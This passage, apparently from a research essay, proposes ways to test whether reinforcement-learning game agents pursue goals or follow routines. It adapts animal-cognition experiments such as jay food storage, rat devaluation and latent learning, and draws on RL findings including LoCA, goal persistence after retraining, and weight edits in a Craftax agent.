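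Testers have to use the discount factor from the agent's own training to calculate how much reward a detour loses. Both versions of Keys and Chests used γ = 0.999, so the 20-step detour reduces a chest's value by only 2 percent, and training did little to discourage small detours. In the grid version, even a 128-step delay reduces a chest's value by only 12 percent, so the main drawback of collecting keys is the risk that the episode ends with chests unopened. A detour long enough to make the agent lose a chest is a much stronger test than one that only delays opening it.

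### Birds that store food

Biologists face the same problem with animals that hide food for later. Some hoarding is a fixed routine. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels in isolation, on liquid food and without soil to dig in. When he gave them nuts, they scratched at the bare floor, put the nuts down and made the movements of covering them with earth.

Western scrub-jays seem to be more flexible. Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the Future by Western Scrub-Jays*, shut each bird in one of two rooms on alternate mornings. One room always had breakfast and the other never did. Until the test, the birds received only powdered food, which they couldn't store. One evening they unexpectedly got whole pine nuts, which they could store in either room. They put about three times as many in the room without breakfast as in the other.

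In a second experiment, the birds got breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. They tended to store each food in the room that usually lacked it. They had no earlier chance to learn that storing food in these rooms would benefit them, so a practised routine for the rooms can't explain the results.

The birds may still be following a simpler rule, storing more food wherever they have been hungry or wherever a food has been missing, without anticipating the next morning. In most natural settings this rule and real planning would lead to the same behaviour.

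Another objection is that the birds may just store what they want to eat at the moment. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton (2007) addressed this in *Western Scrub-Jays Anticipate Future Needs Independently of Their Current Motivational State* by giving jays their fill of one food before storing and of another before recovery. The jays came to favour storing the food they would want at recovery, even though they had just eaten their fill of it. But this preference appeared only after they had recovered some of their stores, so they could have learned it from the reward of finding the right food.

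Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) later tried to separate planning from the simpler rule in *Testing Two Competing Hypotheses for Eurasian Jays' Caching for the Future*. They arranged the feeding schedule so that the two explanations predicted different patterns of storage. In both experiments the jays followed neither pattern, and an even spread across the storage places fitted the data best. Eurasian jays are a different species from scrub-jays, so the result doesn't refute the scrub-jay studies, but it leaves the case for planning weaker than it first looked.

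The breakfast experiment is a good model for testing game agents because it changed the birds' future need while leaving their present supply the same. It also measured their first response, before they could learn from the outcome.

### A surplus of coal in Crafter

Coal is the best material for a similar test in Crafter. In the game's code (Hafner, 2021), only the iron pickaxe and the iron sword require coal, one piece each. Tools don't wear out, and a second pickaxe or sword earns nothing, so an agent can't make good use of more than two pieces in an episode. Stone is less suitable because the agent can always use extra pieces to block monsters or fill in water.

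The player also earns a point for the first piece of coal it mines in an episode and for the first of each iron tool it makes, even if it already has these things in its inventory. The agent therefore has to mine a piece of coal before the test begins, and make both iron tools itself in the worlds where it is to have them. After that, the tester can adjust the inventory and vary four things separately:

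- Present stock: the agent starts with one piece of coal or with five.
- Future use: it has made neither iron tool or both.
- Scarcity: coal is rare or common. Everything else stays the same, unlike in CrafterOOD's scarce worlds, which also had more zombies.
- Storage limit: the inventory holds up to five pieces or up to nine.

The game normally limits each item to nine, cutting any larger amount back to nine at the end of each step. If a player with nine pieces of coal mines another, the new piece disappears from the map without adding to the inventory, but the game's hidden count of collected coal still goes up. The tester can use this count to measure pickups that the inventory doesn't show.

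The screen has no numerals above 9, so raising the limit would make it display a symbol the agent has never seen. Lowering the limit to five avoids this. An agent that starts with five pieces then has a full inventory under the lower limit and spare room under the original, although its screen looks the same in both cases.

In each world, an unclaimed reward lies straight ahead and a piece of coal lies in view at the end of a 20-step detour. For an agent trained with γ = 0.95, the detour reduces the discounted value of that reward by 64 percent. The explanations predict the following choices, assuming coal is worth the detour when the agent needs it.

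| Situation | Routine "coal in view, so mine it" | Coal as a means | Coal for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece, no iron tools, coal rare | mines | mines | mines |
| Same, but coal common | mines | may leave it for later | mines |
| Same as first row, but with both iron tools | mines | leaves it | mines |
| Same as first row, but with five pieces | mines | leaves it | mines |
| Five pieces, no iron tools, room for only five | mines | leaves it | mines until it learns the limit |
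| Same as first row, but coal across water | doesn't reach it | crosses and mines | crosses and mines |
| Both iron tools, coal across water | doesn't reach it | leaves it | crosses and mines |

The first two rows identify an agent that stocks up against scarcity. The rarity of coal should affect such an agent's behaviour only while it still has a use for coal, so the effect should disappear once it has both iron tools. The agent needs memory, and training in both worlds where coal is rare and worlds where it is common, because it can't judge from a single view of the map how rare coal is elsewhere.

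A more elaborate routine, such as "coal in view and no iron pickaxe in the inventory, so mine it", could produce the same behaviour as a planner in several of the table's dry-land rows, so the table also includes water. To cross it, the player has to place a stone on the water and then dig the stone out, which leaves a path. The tester should first check that the agent will do this for an unclaimed reward. If crossing water was common in training, the agent may have a routine for that too, and the tester needs a less familiar obstacle.

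The agent may also mine some coal just to get past it. To measure this, the tester can replace the spare coal with ordinary stone and count how often the agent digs through the same cells.

The starting inventory should also include a wooden pickaxe, because the code doesn't let a player mine coal without one, even with an iron pickaxe. If the tester left it out, even an agent with a drive to collect coal for its own sake would collect none.

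## Changing the value of food or tools after training

Another test takes something that was useful throughout training, such as food, and makes it worthless afterwards, whereas a spare piece of coal is useless from the moment the agent sees it. Psychologists developed this method, called devaluation, because a hungry rat pressing a lever for pellets looks purposeful whether or not it is pressing to get the pellets.

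### Spoiling the food a rat works for

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second kind regardless of what they did. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food it had pressed for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. When they tested the rats with the lever, which no longer delivered anything, the first group pressed less than the control group.

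Both groups had learned to dislike a food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. In later tests, the two aversions were about equally strong.

The test only works if the lever gives no pellets. If pressing still produced them, a rat could press, taste one and then press less, which takes only ordinary learning from a bad result. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that this lever gives that food and that the food is nasty. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) name the same two requirements in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*: the agent must know what its action leads to, and it must use the outcome's current value when deciding whether to act.

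After moderate practice, rats usually press a lever less for a devalued food, but after long practice they often keep pressing. Psychologists call this a habit, meaning a routine that the surroundings trigger regardless of what its result is now worth.

*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a 2019 review, notes that in many studies animals stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training.

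*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes an explanation that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005. They suggested that the brain has one system that plans with a model of the world and another that stores how much reward each action has brought. The brain relies on whichever system gives the more certain estimate, and the stored values become more certain with practice. An agent trained with PPO has no such planner, so more practice can't shift it from planning to habit. The rat results therefore give no rule for how much training it takes to turn a game agent's behaviour into a routine.

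### Food that comes anyway

A tester can also leave the food as good as ever and make the action pointless. Psychologists call this contingency degradation. They measure how much an action matters by

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a procedure in which the first press in any second had a 1 in 20 chance of producing a pellet. The researchers then also delivered the same pellets for free, with a 1 in 20 chance in every second without a press. Pressing no longer made a pellet more likely (ΔP fell from 0.05 to 0), so a rat that presses to get food has no reason to continue.

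Rats notice when their food no longer depends on pressing a lever. In *Updating of action–outcome associations is prevented by inactivation*, healthy rats in this situation pressed less in the third session than in the first. Rats given a drug that silenced part of the brainstem kept pressing at much the same rate.

Devaluation changes the value of the food, while contingency degradation changes the effect of the action. Because the two tests reveal different gaps in an agent's knowledge, an agent may pass one and fail the other.

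### Why people rarely form habits in the laboratory

For years, only one experiment had shown that longer practice makes people insensitive to devaluation. In that experiment, from 2009, Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for snacks, some for one day and others for three, and then eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack, while the one-day group pressed less.

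De Wit and colleagues tried and failed five times to produce such an effect. In one experiment, people pressed a foot pedal to prevent a mild electric shock to the left or right wrist. Some practised with each warning signal twice and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, which made pressing for that wrist pointless. More practice did not make people more likely to keep pressing. Two of the other attempts repeated the snack experiment.

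Contingency degradation gave the same result. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, gave people four times as much practice with one key as with another over three days. In training, pressing earned coins 60 percent of the time and waiting earned nothing (ΔP = 0.6). In the test, waiting earned coins 90 percent of the time (ΔP = −0.3). In the first of three experiments, the average response rate fell from 0.90 to 0.38 presses per second for the heavily practised key and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. None of the experiments showed an effect of extra practice.

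Two other teams repeated the snack experiment and found no effect of practice, but many of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack after just one day. The teams concluded that the task forms habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these participants still wanted the snack because they didn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later.

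Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. Most of the 107 participants stopped working for it, however long they had practised. The devaluation tended to have been less effective for those who continued, and misunderstanding the instructions made continuing more likely. The researchers found a similar link when they reanalysed the two earlier teams' data.

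A tester of game agents can make the same mistake. Suppose the tester changes Crafter so that eating a cow lowers the player's health, and lets the agent learn this. Losing 8 of the player's 9 health points reduces the reward by 0.8, but the first cow of the episode still earns a full point for the achievement, for a net gain of 0.2. An agent that keeps eating the first cow may therefore be calculating correctly. The tester also has to remove the achievement reward and check separately for each trained agent that the food has lost its value.

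### Rats that already knew the maze

In an experiment published in 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik raised the value of a place. They put hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day. For ten days the third group kept taking wrong turns. Soon after the food appeared, its rats made about as few errors as those that had always found food.

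The rats had evidently learned the layout before they had any use for it, which psychologists call latent learning. An agent that wanders past coal may likewise know how to get it. The experiment's structure is also useful for testing agents, because the rats discovered the change at the end of the maze and it altered the turns they took from the beginning.

### Swapped rewards and swapped routes

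An agent can revise its behaviour after a change in reward without being able to work out the consequences of its actions afresh. Carvalho and colleagues explain this with an experiment that Momennejad and colleagues ran on people in 2017. The participants first learned two sequences:

- start 1 → middle 3 → end 5, which pays $10
- start 2 → middle 4 → end 6, which pays $1

They then saw only the second halves of the sequences again, with either the payments or the routes changed. In reward revaluation, the payments were swapped, so end 5 paid $1 and end 6 paid $10. In transition revaluation, the payments stayed the same, but middle 3 now led to end 6 and middle 4 to end 5. Both changes made start 2 the better choice. The participants had to choose between the two starts without having seen either since the change.

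One way to choose is to store, for each situation, which situations usually follow it. This store is called a successor representation. The agent combines it with the current rewards:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

M(s, s′) is how often the agent expects to visit s′ after s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward at s′. Ignoring discounting, start 1 is worth $10 after the first lesson because M links it to end 5. When the payments swap, the agent updates R, and the value of start 1 drops to $1 at once. When the routes cross, R is unchanged and M still links start 1 to end 5. The agent hasn't returned to start 1 to update M, so it still values start 1 at $10 and chooses wrongly.

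| What the agent has stored | Rewards swapped | Routes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| The value of each start | chooses wrongly | chooses wrongly |
| Which situations follow each start | chooses correctly | chooses wrongly |
| What each single step leads to | chooses correctly | chooses correctly |

People adapted both when the rewards were swapped and when the routes were crossed, but did better with swapped rewards. Momennejad and colleagues took this as a sign that people mix planning with stored predictions. A pure planner that learns new rewards faster than new routes would show the same pattern, so they added a third test. Participants chose their own way and learned to avoid unrewarding places, which would then barely figure in their stored predictions. Later, one of the avoided places became valuable. Although only a reward had changed, people did about as badly as with crossed routes,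 which faster reward learning can't explain.

An agent may also plan with chunks of behaviour, such as "chop, craft, mine", and decide only which chunk to start. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, point out that such an agent also adapts well when a reward changes but badly when the steps inside a chunk stop working. They suggest using its exact path to distinguish it from an agent with a successor representation. In their example task, rats run down a central track and must turn left, turn right or alternate, depending on a rule that changes without notice. Planning with chunks should produce a different fixed path down the track for each rule, whereas with a successor representation the path should look the same under every rule.

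In Minecraft, ending the reward for diamonds is a reward revaluation, and making the iron pickaxe useless against diamond ore is a transition revaluation. An agent with stored predictions could stop making pickaxes in the first case and continue in the second. It would be treating the pickaxe as a means, but only when the reward changes. A tester who ran only the first test would overestimate how well the agent understands what the pickaxe is for.

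### The Local Change Adaptation test

*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of experiment into Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), a test for learning algorithms. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test. The map has two end points, T1 and T2, and reaching either one ends the episode.

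1. The agent trains from starting points all over the map. T1 pays 4, T2 pays 2 and everything else pays nothing.
2. The tester cuts the reward at T1 from 4 to 1, without any signal to the agent.
3. The agent continues training, but now starts every episode in a small zone around T1. It can't leave the zone except by ending the episode, so all its new experience comes from there.
4. At intervals during both stages of training, the tester freezes the agent and has it play from starting points all over the map.

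Suppose an agent is ten steps from each end. With the discount factor of 0.97 that van Seijen and colleagues used in their grid world, a reward ten steps away is worth 0.97¹⁰ = 0.737 of its undiscounted value.

| | Going to T1 | Going to T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 4 × 0.737 = 2.95 | 2 × 0.737 = 1.47 |
| After the cut | 1 × 0.737 = 0.74 | 2 × 0.737 = 1.47 |

The better end gives twice the reward of the other, both before and after the cut. A reward halves in value over about 23 steps, so the agent should choose the better end unless that end is at least 23 steps further away than the other. Cutting the reward at one end therefore reverses the right choice across most of the map, except inside the zone, where the agent can reach only T1.

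As in the rat experiment, where the rats learned that the food was nasty, the agent learns near T1 that T1 has lost its value and then has to make its choice in a different place. The test also controls for capability, because Wan and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether an agent can adapt if it never learns to play well before T1's value is cut.

### Why two of three planners fail

Wan and colleagues tried the test on three simple planners in a grid world where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. Each planner learned a model of where its actions lead and what they pay. It also kept a value for every cell of the grid, and at each step it used the model to recalculate one of these values. For the planners that predict one step ahead, the calculation is

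V(s) ← max [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where r is the predicted reward for action a in cell s, p is the predicted probability of landing in cell s′, and the maximum runs over the possible actions.

| Planner | Its model predicts | Value it recalculates | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | one step ahead | a random cell's | adapts |
| mb-1-c | one step ahead | the current cell's | fails |
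| mb-2-r | two steps ahead | a random cell's | fails |

All three learned the original task about equally well, so nothing in their training scores would have warned a tester.

Mb-1-r adapts because it keeps recalculating values for cells it isn't visiting. The new information about T1 spreads from cell to cell through the model until the values across the whole grid lead the agent to T2.

Mb-1-c recalculates only the value of the cell it is in. During retraining, that cell is always inside the zone, so every value outside still reflects the old reward of 4. In the evaluation, this planner mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. The old values probably make the agent turn round at the edge of the zone, where the cells ahead have low values and the cells behind have high ones, and then return because the highest values are near the edge.

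Mb-2-r has a different fault. It learned to predict where it would be in two steps while it was heading for T1, and those predictions depend on what it does at the second step. Its model therefore implies that a step towards T2 will tend to be followed by a step back. The successor representation has the same fault, because its predictions also assume that the agent will keep behaving as before.

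Sarsa(λ), which has no model, also failed to adapt, but it scored higher than the two failing planners because it kept walking to T1 and collecting the remaining point. A tester who counted only trips to T1 would have ranked the two planners above it and might have credited mb-1-c with giving up a worthless goal. The second end point prevents this mistake, because an agent that has understood the change goes to T2 instead of T1.

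Looking further ahead can help an agent learn a task but make it worse at adapting. Van Seijen and colleagues compared models that predict one, two and five steps ahead in the same way as mb-2-r. They scored each model by regret, the sum over training steps of the share of evaluation episodes in which the agent fails to reach the better end in time. Going from the one-step to the five-step model lowered regret from about 43,000 to 34,500 when the agents learned the new task from scratch, but raised it from about 1,700 to 34,800 when they had to adapt after the cut.

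### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

In 2020, van Seijen and colleagues ran the test on MuZero, the first well-known agent to be tested this way, which learns a model and uses it to search through possible actions. They used Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was standing almost still at the bottom. MuZero's best regret was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ) and zero for an ideal planner. Wan and colleagues think MuZero struggled partly because, like mb-1-c, it updates its value estimates only for situations it has visited. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried PlaNet, another agent that plans with a learned model, but the test was inconclusive because PlaNet couldn't solve Mountain Car in the first place.

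Wan and colleagues gave PlaNet an easier task and added DreamerV2, the agent that Hafner watched planting saplings in Crafter. The agents saw images of a two-jointed arm and had to hold its tip on one of two targets. Both learned the task, but neither adapted after the reward cut.

The cause was the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which these agents keep learning. When the researchers left the buffer alone, it still held many experiences in which T1 gave a reward of 4, so DreamerV2's estimate of the reward there stayed too high. When they cleared the buffer at the cut and restarted it with 50 episodes of random play, DreamerV2 learned the new reward at T1 but lost what it had learned about rewards elsewhere on the map.

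Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found a remedy in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. When the agent has a new experience, their buffer looks for old ones from nearby situations and, if there are too many, deletes the oldest. Two situations count as near if the agent can get from one to the other in few actions, which a separate network learns to judge from random play. New experiences at T1 thus push out the old ones from T1 and leave memories of the rest of the map intact. (PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences, so for them the researchers kept the old sequences but blanked out their outdated rewards.)

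With this buffer, both agents came close to the best possible score after the cut. A neural-network version of Dyna, an older planning method, had failed with an ordinary buffer but also came close with this one. In Mountain Car, about 30,000 stored experiences were enough, while the ordinary buffer held 4.5 million.

In the 2023 experiments, DreamerV2 with a large ordinary buffer estimated the reward at T1 at about 2.5 after the cut, while the reward at T2 was 2. An agent with that estimate should go to T1, just as a participant who still likes the snack should press for it. The devaluation had not fully worked, and the agent's choice was sensible given its wrong estimate.

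These results are for agents from 2019 and 2020, and they don't carry over to DreamerV3 or Dreamer 4, which are designed and trained differently. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also tested the remedy only by changing rewards, not what actions lead to. The arm in their test needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, while getting a diamond in Minecraft takes thousands.

### Hungry, full, poisoned and blunted

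The simplest way to devalue food in a survival game is to fill the food meter. Crafter suits this test well because its separate food and water meters can stand in for the rats' two foods. The tester places the agent halfway between a cow and a lake. In half of the trials food is full and water is low, and in the other half the levels are reversed. An agent that is merely less active when full would go to neither, so the comparison rules out lower activity as the explanation for a change in the agent's choice.

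| Explanation | Open ground | Cow and lake both behind an unfamiliar obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Routine "cow in view, so strike" | cow, even when full | reaches neither |
| Routines that also check the meters | whichever is low | reaches neither |
| Food and water as means | whichever is low | whichever is low |
| Food for its own sake | cow, even when full | cow, even when full |

The agent should have eaten and drunk earlier in the episode, so that it has already earned the points available from the cow and the lake. An agent without memory can't tell that it has already eaten and drunk, so the test needs an agent with memory, or one that never earned points for eating and drinking. The obstacle needs the same capability control as the walled plant.

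A frozen agent can take the satiety test because it saw full and empty meters throughout training. This also weakens the test, because the agent had ample opportunity to learn a rule about meters. Poisonous cows would be new to the agent, but it would have no way to respond to the change before its first bite.

LoCA offers a way to avoid this problem. After normal training, the agent continues to learn in small fenced pens, each with a cow beside it, where eating reduces its reward. The tester then freezes its weights and puts it in an open world, hungry, with no cow in view and a choice between grassland, where cows live, and a ripe plant further off. If it heads for the plant from the start, what it learned about cows has changed a decision that it never practised in the pens. Following Adams and Dickinson, the tester should also teach a second group of agents in the pens that plants are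 poisonous, to distinguish a specific change from a general reluctance to eat. The tester should count only where the agent goes before its first bite, because an agent with memory could learn from the bite itself.

Success is harder to interpret when the agent uses a neural network. In a grid world with a separate value for each cell, experience in the zone can change the values of other cells only through planning. A network uses the same connections for similar images, so what it learns in the pen can affect its behaviour in the open world without any planning. An agent that avoids every cow it sees may have learned a new routine of turning away whenever a cow is in view. The cow should therefore be out of view when the agent makes its choice, and the pens should look different from the grassland.

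To test how an agent responds when a tool becomes useless, the tester could first train it with a reward of 4 for a diamond, 2 for eating a ripe plant and nothing for the pickaxe. With a discount factor of 0.997, the diamond is the better choice as long as it takes at most 230 steps longer than the plant. The agent then continues training in a closed cave, with an iron pickaxe in its inventory and a diamond in front of it. For one group, the reward for the diamond drops to 1. For the other, it stays at 4 but the pickaxe no longer breaks the diamond. Back in the open world with an empty inventory, an agent that plans step by step should go for the plant in both groups. An agent with stored predictions should go for the plant only in the first group, and in the second it should set off to make a pickaxe it can't use. As with removing the diamond, the maze with keys and chests may be a more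 practical setting.

Contingency degradation is easy to add. The tester refills the food meter at random moments, with the same probability whether or not the agent has just eaten. Food is still as useful as before, but hunting for it is no longer worthwhile. The test only works if the agent is still learning or has a long enough memory to detect the change.

### Does failing show that there was no goal?

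One fair criticism of LoCA's original scoring is that it measures how quickly an agent relearns, and an agent can have a goal without being quick to revise it. Van Seijen and colleagues let the agent train on the whole map again after the local retraining, and measured how long it took to choose T2. Wan and colleagues dropped that measure because almost any learning algorithm will learn to choose T2 once it can experience the whole map. How fast it does so depends on many things besides planning, such as how well it explores.

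Slow learning can't explain a failure in the simplified test, however, if the local retraining lasts long enough. When Van Seijen and colleagues slowed an ideal planner's learning by a factor of ten, its regret when learning from scratch rose from about 7,300 to 78,800, but it still chose T2 from the first evaluation after the local retraining. mb-1-c fails because what it learns near T1 never spreads to the rest of the grid, however long it trains there.

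An agent can fail this test while still pursuing the reward if it has not learned about the change, just as someone who walks to a shop without knowing that it has closed still wants bread. DreamerV2 failed with one replay buffer and passed with another, so its failure was evidence about its memory, not about whether it was pursuing the reward. A success is therefore more informative than a failure, once the tester has ruled out spillover.

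Testing the agent at two distances makes a failure easier to interpret. Suppose an agent has been taught in the pens that cows are poisonous. If it still eats a cow standing right beside it, the devaluation hasn't worked, and we can't infer anything about its goals from the test. If it leaves that cow alone but still crosses the map to look for others, it has registered the change but hasn't applied it to the earlier decision to seek cows out. It may be following a memorized routine, pursuing cows for their own sake, or treating them as a means whose value it hasn't updated.

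An unfamiliar obstacle on the way to the cows can distinguish the routine from the other two explanations. To separate those two, the tester can extend the training in the pens and repeat the test at intervals. If the agent gradually stops searching for distant cows without returning to the open world, its search probably depended on the value of a cow. If it never stops, both explanations remain possible, because an agent built like mb-1-c would also keep searching.

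## Training on a second reward to see what persists

In LoCA, the tester cuts the reward at one place and leaves the rest of the task alone. A more drastic design replaces the goal. The agent trains on one reward until it is competent, then trains on a different one. The tester then freezes the network and offers choices that neither reward covered. For example, if the first reward was for reaching a blue diamond and the second for reaching a red cross, the tester can put a blue ring and a green plus in a new maze and record which one the agent goes to. If only the latest training mattered, the tester would not expect the agent to favour blue.

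### One object in training, two in the test

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks with PPO in random mazes of 8 by 8 cells. Each maze held one black, red or blue object shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Reaching the object gave 1 point and ended the episode, and each step that didn't reach it subtracted 0.1 points.

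The researchers trained twelve agents for 3 million steps, each on one of the twelve possible objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108 including the original twelve.

Each test maze held two objects from a set of 24 that included a new colour (green) and two new shapes. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

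Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between such pairs. To check whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, as in chess ratings:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 200 points means that the agent should choose A 76 percent of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. The scores picked the right favourite in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, leaving out near-ties. (This average also covers 190 further agents, most of the 298 in the full data set, which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.)

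The agents were therefore not wandering at random, since a wandering agent would run into both objects about equally often. They had not memorized a sequence of moves either, because every episode took place in a new maze. But their consistent choices are only limited evidence of a goal, because a network with the routine "if a cross is in view, approach it", and a weaker version of it for rings, would also choose consistently. Only about a fifth of the cells were walls, so such a routine would seldom get stuck.

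### What the first stage left behind

An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. To check this across all the two-stage agents, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in whether the first goal had a certain feature. The feature scored much higher if it had been part of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked it.

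The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red object of another shape, and then on a red cross, came to favour red more strongly and valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. For such pairs, the cross shape often scored much lower when the red cross was the second goal. The researchers saw no strong effect of order when the two goals had nothing in common.

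The lasting effect of first-stage goals also varied by feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. A tester who used a black object might wrongly conclude that first-stage goals have little lasting effect.

A simple explanation for the persistence is that the first goal never appeared in the second-stage mazes. An agent still drawn to blue diamonds lost no reward, so training did nothing to discourage the attraction. A harder test would keep the old goal in the second-stage mazes as a worthless distractor. A ten-step detour to it would lose the agent a full point, as much as it earns for reaching the new goal. Some of the 190 extra agents did train with distractors in the second stage, but Brown and Young left them out of their analysis of persistence.

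### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. The model replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w. An object's value is

v = φ · Sw

where φ marks the object's colour and shape. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. The probabilities of reaching object A, object B or neither are in the proportion e^(v_A) : e^(v_B) : 1.

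Simulated training on a goal changes w until the goal's value reaches a ceiling of 1/τ, where τ is a constant that allows for imperfect training. If training runs to completion without distractors, the change is

w ← w + (1/τ − v) · Sᵀφ / |Sᵀφ|²

with v the goal's value before the change. The next stage starts from the resulting w.

A simplified version shows why order matters. If all features start at zero, gain value equally fast and don't affect each other, the ceiling is 1.43 with the fitted τ of about 0.70.

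| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

When the second stage begins, red already accounts for half of the new goal's value. Red and the new shape share the remaining half, so the new shape gains only a quarter of the total. Psychologists call this effect blocking in animals. The old shape keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. After training on the red diamond and then the red cross, this simplified agent would prefer the diamond (1.79) to the cross (1.43).

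The table compares the real model, which has 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, with cruder versions. The error measures how far the predicted frequencies are from the observed ones. The last column leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

| Version | Error on held-out training histories | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only one-stage agents | Right favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
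| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 79.0% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 78.6% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 71.7% |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions clearly worse, which confirms that it still affects the agents' choices. The order of the stages hardly matters for prediction, and for most pairs it is enough to know which features training has ever rewarded. These results come from one type of network in one kind of maze, with one training run per history.

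### Final goals and tools

Both stages rewarded the agents directly for reaching an object, and the episode then ended, so no object could be a means to anything else. The closest parallel in Minecraft is VPT's pickaxe, which also had its own reward. Brown and Young's results don't show whether an agent's pursuit of something only as a means would persist in the same way.

A version with tools could use keys and chests. In the first stage, only opening chests would earn a reward, and some mazes would have keys but no chests, so that the agent could learn when keys are useless. The second stage would reward reaching a gem, in mazes without keys or chests. The tester would then stop training the agent and offer it a key and an unfamiliar object in a maze without chests. An agent that treats keys as a means should not prefer the key. If the agent does prefer it, the tester would still need to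 add an obstacle to distinguish a routine from a drive.

Retraining in Minecraft has so far produced only weak evidence. *From diamond mining to open world survival* describes an attempt to retrain VPT in five phases, each rewarding different materials on the way to an iron sword. The agent either kept its old behaviour or wandered at random. The researchers suggest that an internal goal from its earlier training overrode the new rewards, but they did not test this. The agent may also have had too little practice to learn anything new, since each phase lasted only 10,000 game ticks, about eight minutes of play, in ten copies of the game.

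The same researchers also rewarded VPT only for collecting items. It gathered materials well but did not learn to eat or build shelters, and it kept dying of hunger or from dangers at night. Staying alive would have let it collect more, so an agent can evidently fail to develop a drive for something that would help it.

### Redirecting a Craftax agent

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a study posted on LessWrong, looks for goals inside a network that plays Craftax, a more complex relative of Crafter. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million weights and a memory of past observations, had trained with PPO for a billion steps on the game's usual achievements.

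The author first used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict information from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted the agent's next achievement, the next items it would gather and craft, and the next cell it would interact with. They were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation, because the inventory and surroundings usually made the agent's next action clear. When the author used the probes' results to alter the network's activity, the agent did not pursue other goals.

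The author then tried changing the weights:

1. Train the agent for another 50 million steps with a single reward, such as one for killing cows, and penalize changes to the weights.
2. Find the weights that changed most and copy only those into the original network.
3. Let this network play 1,000 episodes and measure how much of the new reward it collects.

The author did this for twelve rewards, which covered hunting four kinds of creature, making torches or arrows, gathering four materials, and placing stone on water or lava. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 percent of the network, into the original agent was enough for it to do as well as the retrained one. Copying the weights for two rewards at once mostly produced an agent that pursued both.

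The author thinks the agent has partly adjustable reflexes tied to particular goals, and no long-range reasoning that someone could redirect to an arbitrary goal. Retraining the agent for coal, for instance, may only have strengthened its existing reactions to coal.

### Reflexes or something more?

The probes are the weaker part of the case. A probe can do equally well on the raw observation even if the network has goals. A hungry agent with a real drive for food will probably go to the cow beside it, and anyone who sees the hunger level and the cow can predict this. The result also depends on the kind of observation. This agent received symbols, but the game can also supply images. *Craftax* (2024) notes that images add the work of learning to represent what is in them. With images, the raw-observation probe would probably have done worse, and the same agent might have seemed to have goals.

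Probes can find plans in some networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes on the network's activity did far better than probes on the observation, and changing the plans inside the network changed what the agent did.

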